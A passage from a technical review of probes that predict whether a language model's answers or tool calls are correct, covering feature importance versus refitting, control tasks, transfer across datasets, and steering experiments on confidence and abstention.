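For Llama 3 8B, the forest loses only 0.001 without the earlier layers but 0.017 without the later ones. If the layers' Gini importances were as even as Subramani and colleagues describe, the earlier layers held about 45% of the total. Almost all of that importance must have come from fitting noise or from information that other features also provide. An engineer could skip the earlier layers' BERTScores and nearly halve the extra computation with almost no loss.

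The logistic regression gains only 0.005 from all 31 layer similarities combined, so the lack of a clear pattern in their coefficients across layers is unsurprising.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are similar, but for Llama 3.2 3B the earlier layers are more useful than the later ones in both classifiers, and removing confidence does not lower the forest's score. The logistic regression scores 0.071 without confidence and 0.057 with confidence alone, the latter barely above the no-information baseline of about 0.054. Subramani and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers is more useful and that confidence is an important feature, which fits the two larger models better than the smaller one.

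They report no intervals for these comparisons, but the score per call allows a rough estimate for Llama 3 8B. If two probes typically differ by 0.1 in the probability they give a call, the difference in their utility AUCs has a standard error of about 0.003 on 750 calls, or about 0.006 if they differ by 0.2. The loss of 0.015 from removing confidence is probably real, while the loss of 0.001 from removing the earlier layers could easily be noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the reversal between earlier and later layers depends on differences of 0.005 and 0.008, which are one to three standard errors by the same estimate, so it needs to be checked on more data.

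### A top-ranked final layer

*LLM Microscope* (October 2025) shows a similar mismatch between how highly features rank and how much the classifier needs them. Liu and colleagues trained random forests on logit-lens summaries from every layer of six language models. On TriviaQA, the final layer's entropy and cross-entropy had the highest Gini importances in all six, and features from roughly the last five layers generally ranked above the rest. Here, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a layer gives to the token the model eventually writes.

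They then trained one forest on the final layer alone and another on all the other layers. The forest without the final layer had the higher AUROC for all six models, on both TriviaQA and MMLU. On TriviaQA it did about as well as the forest trained on every layer, whose AUROC ranged from 0.747 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.847 for Llama 2 13B. So the top-ranked features were almost entirely replaceable, presumably because the layers just below the final one make similar predictions.

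Liu and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers can carry more information about correctness than the final layer. They may be right, but their comparison also favours the forest with more features. If a model always writes its most probable token, that token's rank at the final layer is always 1 and it always belongs to the most probable set, so entropy and cross-entropy are the only final-layer features that vary. Liu and colleagues also put no limit on tree depth and allowed final groups with a single answer, the conditions under which the one-feature MICE forest failed. A logistic regression on the same two features would show how much of the gap comes from overfitting.

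They also trained forests on one layer at a time, so each forest had the same number of features. Early layers predicted correctness about as well as later ones. This is better evidence that the signal is present well before the final layer, which would be hard to guess from an importance ranking concentrated in the last five layers.

### Four families of signals

In a larger study, *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (September 2026), Liu, Tang and Tung ran both kinds of test on the same probes. They divided the internal signals of Qwen3.5-9B into four families: the hidden state at layer 17, statistics of the token probabilities, what each layer adds to the hidden state, and attention, which measures how much the model draws on each earlier token. They trained a small neural network on each of the 15 possible combinations of families, then used a search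 to choose a few of these networks and merged their outputs into a detector called BEATRICE.

Hidden states were the best single family by a wide margin. The weaker families correctly classified between a third and a half of the answers that the hidden-state probe got wrong. Liu, Tang and Tung present this as evidence that the families complement one another, but a random detector would do at least as well. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many answers as were wrong, so the hidden-state probe's mistakes were split equally between wrong answers it missed and right answers it flagged. If 70% of answers are wrong, a detector that flags 70% at random corrects 70% of the misses and 30% of the false alarms, which is half of the mistakes.

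Refitting gives better evidence. The table shows the AUROC when the model answered from memory. The networks were trained on three datasets of multi-step reasoning questions, and the last three columns show results on datasets they had not seen.

| Families used | Same datasets as training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
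| The other three families | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| Selected combination of all four | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |

Adding the weaker families to the hidden states raises the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.019, far less than the share of corrected mistakes might suggest. Liu, Tang and Tung checked the gains with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test answers and recalculates the difference between two probes. On Natural Questions, the gain was 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.032. When the model answered with supporting passages in the prompt, the gain on the original datasets was 0.005, and the interval included zero. The weaker families seem to help most on unfamiliar questions.

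On the familiar datasets, the other three families together do almost as well as the hidden states alone. Yet the trained networks depend heavily on hidden states. When Liu, Tang and Tung replaced the hidden-state inputs with their average values without refitting the network, 38.5% of its decisions changed, compared with between 3.4% and 12.0% for the other families. Testing only the fitted network would therefore suggest that hidden states are indispensable, but refitting shows that other signals can replace them on familiar questions. On Natural Questions, the AUROC falls by 0.060 without hidden states, so there they provide information that the other families lack.

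The study also removed signals by part of the text instead of by family. Removing the signals from the answer's tokens and retraining caused the largest loss in most comparisons, but the AUROC on the original datasets fell only from 0.839 to 0.831 without supporting passages and from 0.932 to 0.919 with them. Much of the information in the answer's signals can therefore be recovered from the question and the passages.

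In another check, Liu, Tang and Tung tested a ranking of attention heads, the separate units that compute attention within each layer. The eight highest-ranked heads held 8.6% of the total importance, compared with 6.3% if all heads had been equally important. Disabling those eight affected the network no more than disabling eight random heads. The ranking was therefore of little use for finding heads that the probe needed, and a reader could not have learned this from the top of the list alone.

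### A short protocol

For a probe like MICE, the following checks need a few hundred fits at most.

1. Cluster the features by their correlations in the training data before looking at any importances. Keep merging clusters until the correlations between them are low, since a group with a close substitute outside it will still appear dispensable. In MICE, raw confidence could form one group and bands of neighbouring layers the others.
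2. Shuffle each group as a unit on held-out answers, at least 50 times, and record the average loss.
3. Refit the probe without each group, and again with each group alone. Choose the depth, penalty and other settings separately for every subset. If a subset scores below the no-information baseline, fix the fit before interpreting the result.
4. Repeat the fits with different random seeds and on resampled training data, keeping related answers together. A paired bootstrap on the test answers alone misses the variation that comes from training.
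5. Report each loss with an interval, next to the loss from removing a random group of the same size.

If shuffling a group causes a large loss but refitting without it does not, the current probe relies on the group, so an engineer can drop it only after retraining. If both losses are large, the group contains information that the other features lack. If both are near zero, the group is probably safe to drop, provided the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a loss that would matter. A large refitting loss with almost no shuffling loss is suspicious, and the first thing to check is the refitted probe's settings.

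## What a reading can say about the language model itself

Shuffling and refitting test a probe and its features, not the language model. Readers often want to learn about the language model too, and usually argue that because the probe predicts correctness and relies on signal X, the model represents its own correctness in X and therefore uses X when it answers. Each of these claims needs evidence that an importance score cannot provide.

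| Claim | Evidence it needs beyond an importance score |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts correctness | Good performance on held-out answers, with labels that measure correctness and related answers kept together |
| The probe relies on signal X | Shuffling of whole groups, because correlated features share and hide importance |
| The language model represents its own correctness in X | Proof that X is more than a trace of something visible, such as length, and that the signal survives new data and new ways of extracting it |
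| The language model uses X | A change to X inside the model that alters its behaviour as predicted |

In MICE, the top-ranked feature, raw confidence, predicts whether a tool call is correct, but the call does not depend on its value. Llama writes each call by taking the most probable token at every step, so halving all the scores from its last layer would change the raw confidence of every call without changing any of its tokens.

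### What the visible text already gives away

A hidden state contains traces of the text the model has read and written, so a probe may only be recovering features that a short script could count. Villuri and colleagues asked small language models to write the conclusion of a logical argument and had two stronger models judge the results. They then compared probes on hidden states with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the ten features reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading. The hidden-state probes reached 0.818 and 0.837, and combining the two gave no improvement. These models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot without looking inside the model.

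Given this result, the probes' AUROC cannot support the claim that the model has private knowledge of its errors. The hidden states may still contain information about correctness, since ten well-chosen numbers may be easier to learn from than thousands of coordinates.

A probe can learn to detect answer length because of how the answers were labelled. Suppose a rule counts an answer as correct when it contains enough of the reference answer's keywords. Long answers contain more words, so they pass more often whether or not they are right. Hidden states carry information about length, and a probe trained on these labels will learn to detect it. It will also score well on a second dataset labelled by the same rule, because long answers pass more often there too. With keyword labels, Villuri and colleagues' probes had a transfer AUROC of 0.856, but the surface features reached 0.870, so the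 probes' score doesn't show that they found a general correctness signal. When the judges replaced the rule, the share of answers counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

Di Cicco partly avoided both problems, because unit tests supplied the labels and the probe ran before the model had written an answer, so it could not use the answer's surface features. Prompt length could still have explained some of the probe's performance. Subtracting its linear effect from each coordinate, with regressions fitted only on the training tasks, lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842, which preserves 90% of its advantage over guessing.

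Subtracting a straight-line fit for length could leave a curved effect of length in the coordinates. That seems unlikely to explain much, since a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network trained on length alone did no better than a logistic regression, which reached 0.657. Other visible properties of the tasks are a more serious concern. The 444 tasks range from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not remove the effects of topic or difficulty. In Villuri and colleagues' logic tasks, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt length, beat every hidden-state probe applied before the answer. Di Cicco's probe may therefore detect that a problem looks hard rather than that this particular model will fail on it.

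How much the hidden state adds depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares each probe with the best of four classifiers that receive only information about the prompt. The classifier with the most information also receives the question's expected difficulty. Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states added little on the paper's own questions. But on two public sets of factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states added 21 to 25 percentage points of accuracy, two to six times the margin for Qwen.

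A nearly perfect probe can still be only slightly better than a classifier that uses the text of the request. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent would ask the user a question or act at once, and the probes reached an AUROC of about 1.0 in the middle and late layers. For Qwen, a classifier given the words of the request and a few facts about its contents reached 0.93 to 0.99.

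Villuri and colleagues also built a test in which the model's answer reveals nothing about whether it is correct. The model reads some premises and a candidate conclusion, then replies YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 candidates follow from the premises, and the other half contain one edit that makes them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B replied YES every time, so its reply was right exactly when the candidate was valid. A probe on layer 18 still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.964 on argument structures absent from its training data.

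Part of this signal came from the candidate sentence alone, since a similar probe reached 0.817 without the premises, presumably because some of the edited sentences sound implausible. The premises mattered far more when the edit only swapped the roles of words, where the AUROC was 0.915 with premises and 0.592 without. In a second test, an ant moves around a grid and the candidate states its final position. Every wrong position was the right one for another path, so the candidate alone gave an AUROC of exactly 0.500. The probe reached 0.704 for paths of two or three moves and 0.581 for longer ones. This is good evidence that the hidden state can contain a partial check of the answer, at least for short computations.

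Most of that information also reaches the model's output. The difference between the final scores for YES and NO, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.887 in the smallest model's logic test. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this difference had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.989 for the probe. A probe on internal signals should therefore have to beat the output probabilities too.

### Control tasks

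A control task keeps the features and the type of probe but replaces the labels with ones that can be predicted only through a suspected shortcut. The control probe's performance therefore shows how well the real probe could do using that shortcut alone. Selectivity is the difference between the two probes' AUROCs. Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in 2019.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used it on their probes of inserted hidden states. States taken from some positions in a step-by-step solution produce the right answer more often than states taken from others, so a probe could do well by detecting position. They tested for this with two sets of control labels. One gave all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but assigned the successes to random questions. The table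 gives the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probes detect more than position, because shuffling within positions lowered the AUROC for all 50 combinations of task and model. The drop was only 0.042 for Qwen on a set of questions about causes, where the real probe was barely better than chance.

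However, both controls also destroy any link between the labels and particular questions, so a probe that recognised easy questions would beat them both. To test for that, an analyst could shuffle the labels among the states of each question, which preserves the question's success rate. For MICE, the analyst would shuffle the labels among calls to the same API. If the control probe then did nearly as well as the real one, MICE would mostly be recognising which tools Llama handles well.

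Shuffled labels are also a better comparison than random directions when an analyst interprets a weight vector. Kirin examined 344 continuations, only 8 of them correct, and measured how much of the direction separating correct from incorrect ones lay within the space of changes used to produce the continuations. That space contained 0.018 of the direction's squared length, slightly more than the 0.014 expected for a random direction. But directions fitted to shuffled labels averaged 0.023, so the apparent effect was no greater than fitting to noise would produce.

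*Human Interventions as Labels* includes a check for mistakes in the code. Its paired requests are identical up to and including a certain token, so their hidden states at that token must be identical too. If a probe can distinguish the two requests there, the experiment has a bug.

### Changing the data, the method and the prompt

If a language model has a general representation of correctness, a probe should find much the same signal in a new dataset. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested this in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found a direction in the hidden states by contrasting correct programs with failed ones, then used it to pick the correct program out of four candidates, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test tasks came from HumanEval, which has short, self-contained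 problems, and BigCodeBench, whose problems require external software libraries.

| Programs used to find the direction | Accuracy on BigCodeBench | Accuracy on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| From the same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| From MBPP+, another set of programming problems | 35% | 43% |
| From tasks written by a language model | 22% | 42% |

These figures are averages over many ways of extracting the signal, and accuracy depended heavily on the method. On BigCodeBench, averaging the hidden states over all the program's tokens gave an accuracy of 71–77% in one set-up, compared with 48–54% for the last token alone. On HumanEval, the last token was better, at 65–75% compared with 50–64%. A BigCodeBench direction found with a prompt that mentioned correctness was 63–69% accurate when the test prompt also mentioned it, but only 37–55% accurate when it did not. Using the difference between class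 means rather than a principal component of the differences was the only choice that was better on both benchmarks.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected a cleaner signal if the correct and incorrect programs differed only in the bug. They made small edits to correct programs, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and kept the edited programs that failed their tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction found from these pairs scored 83.3% on new pairs of the same kind. When used to choose among independently written candidates, it scored 19.6%, compared with 56.7% for directions found from ordinary failed attempts. Choosing the layer on the benchmark raised the 19.6% to 32.9%, so a poor choice of layer caused part of the failure. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, with 47.6% for the edited pairs and 52.8% for ordinary failed attempts.

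Detecting that someone has damaged a correct program is evidently a different task from judging an independent attempt, even though both tasks use the labels "correct" and "incorrect". If a researcher interpreted the weights of a probe trained on the first task as the model's representation of correctness, they would be describing the training pairs as much as the model.

Other signals transfer better. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each probe to the other 24 tasks, the probes beat chance in 587 of 600 cases for both models. Llama's probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 on their original task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. Control probes that could use only position averaged 0.518, so position doesn't explain the transfer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept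 about 81% of its margin on new datasets, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs.

### Changing the hidden state

Even a robust signal may have no effect on the answer. Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones, but it replied YES to all of them. It was so biased toward YES that even its lowest score for YES was above the threshold. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold, which raised the accuracy of the same output scores from 50% to 81%.

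To find out whether a language model uses a signal, researchers change the signal and observe the output. Early methods removed the signal. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues published a procedure that repeatedly fits a linear classifier and deletes the direction it uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used removal to test whether models needed the properties that probes had found. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues published a formula that removes everything a linear classifier could use. If removal leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the model probably did not need the linear part of the signal. A change in behaviour is harder to interpret, because removal may also have destroyed other information. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that probes have proved unreliable for removing concepts.

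Swapping a signal between two inputs gives a more specific prediction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's hidden states. They then took the hidden state for someone born in, say, the 1920s and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the same component from the hidden state of someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

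With the direction from an unpenalised probe, the squared error between the model's decade and the intended one was 13.7, the same as with no swap. The direction from a probe with an L2 penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained to change the output. Yet the unpenalised probe had predicted the birth years best, with a squared error of 0.07 compared with 0.25. Emneby and colleagues measured that error on the names they used for training, which favours the unpenalised probe.

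Their explanation is an extreme case of weight without signal. Along each principal component of the hidden states, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance and λ is the penalty. Suppose n = 8,000 and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A useful component with σ = 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 without a penalty. A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance by chance, typically σ/√n. If its σ is 0.01, dividing by the tiny variance produces a weight of about 1.1, twice that of the useful component. With λ = 80 the two weights become 0.495 and 0.011.

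Such weights can arise even without sampling noise. Emneby and colleagues found the same failure in a small artificial model for which they had every possible input of up to eight tokens. They recommend choosing the penalty by how well the direction works in interventions. Their probes predict numbers rather than whether an answer is correct, but a reader of an unpenalised correctness probe has the same reason to distrust its largest weights.

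Sadeghi and Becker compared detection with steering, which means pushing a hidden state along a direction to change the model's behaviour. They used the family of directions described earlier, which runs from a covariance-corrected discriminant at small λ to the plain difference between class means at large λ. In three models, they tested how well each direction detected true statements and positive reviews, and how strongly steering along it shifted the model towards true answers and positive words.

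A push of strength a along a direction w changes the hidden state h to h + a‖h‖w. A stronger push has a larger effect but also disrupts the rest of the model's behaviour more, so a direction could appear to steer well merely because it causes more disruption. Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect of each push on 200 unrelated sentences, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the push. This divergence is zero if the push changes nothing. For each model and concept, they compared all directions at the same level of side effect, set to that of a modest push along the mean difference.

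Detection was best when λ was near the average variance within a class, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, a direction near the best detector steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, though directions between the two did better. Gemma's mean difference barely detected true statements, with an AUROC of 0.596, but it still steered the model towards them.

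Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model for both concepts gave 60 combinations. In 59 of them, the best steering directions extended further towards the mean difference than the best detecting ones, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

Sadeghi and Becker list several limits. They computed their directions from a formula instead of training probes, and a logistic regression trained on few examples can give a different direction. The budget limits disruption only on unrelated text, so two directions with equal side effects there may disrupt the actual task unequally. They measured changes in the probabilities of answers or words, not whether the model's final answer became correct. The 60 combinations come from just three models and two concepts, so they are far from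 independent.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives direct evidence that models use something like confidence to decide whether to answer. Strengthening confidence signals inside a model made it abstain less often, and suppressing them made it abstain more. Sadeghi and Becker found a related effect when they pushed three models along a direction for "no correct answer available". Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where the model's repeated answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors it repeated consistently. A random push with the same side effect raised abstention on the varied errors by 1 to 9 points. Pushing along the direction corrected few wrong answers, about as many as a random push did. Most training examples for this direction were questions on which the model had abstained, so the direction may represent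 the decision to abstain more than the lack of a correct answer.

Even when pushing the hidden state along one direction changes the model's answers, other directions may have the same effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, 50 to 81 degrees apart, that each turn most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of those openings became full refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its hidden state, had the same success rate. The directions therefore seem to control how the reply begins rather than whether the model has the relevant knowledge.

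Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to raise accuracy itself by rotating the model's hidden state onto a chosen direction before it answered. They built a separate direction for each question from the hidden states that had led to its right answer and those that had not. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, but each successful direction used states already known to produce that question's answer, so it may have supplied the answer instead of a general signal of correctness. A probe has one weight vector for all questions, so it is closer to the direction they got by averaging over all the questions in a task, which left accuracy at 46%.

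### When prediction is enough

A company that wants to send doubtful tool calls to a person needs a probe that predicts errors on the calls it will receive. It doesn't need to know whether the language model represents or uses the signal, and even a shortcut is acceptable if it keeps predicting errors. If ten surface features work better than hidden states, the company should use them, since they also take less compute. Liu, Tang and Tung likewise describe BEATRICE's map of correctness signals as predictive.

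Sadeghi and Becker used a probe this way to decide when to steer Llama towards abstention. Steering on every question made Llama abstain on 7% more of the questions it would have answered correctly. Steering only on questions that the probe flagged reduced this figure to 2% and kept 65% of the added abstentions on uncertain errors. Using the entropy of the first answer token as the flag kept 90% of those abstentions, while losing slightly under half as many correct answers as steering on every question. The choice between the two flags depends on how much a lost correct answer matters, and neither requires a theory of what the model uses.

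The probe's importances and coefficients are still useful for such a system. If a tool-call probe depends heavily on the length of the request, engineers know to retest it when users start writing longer requests. A feature that never varies will have no splits in a forest and no effect on a regression's ranking, and it may be caused by a bug in the code that computes it. Engineers can confirm either problem by examining the feature's values and refitting the probe, without intervening on the language model.
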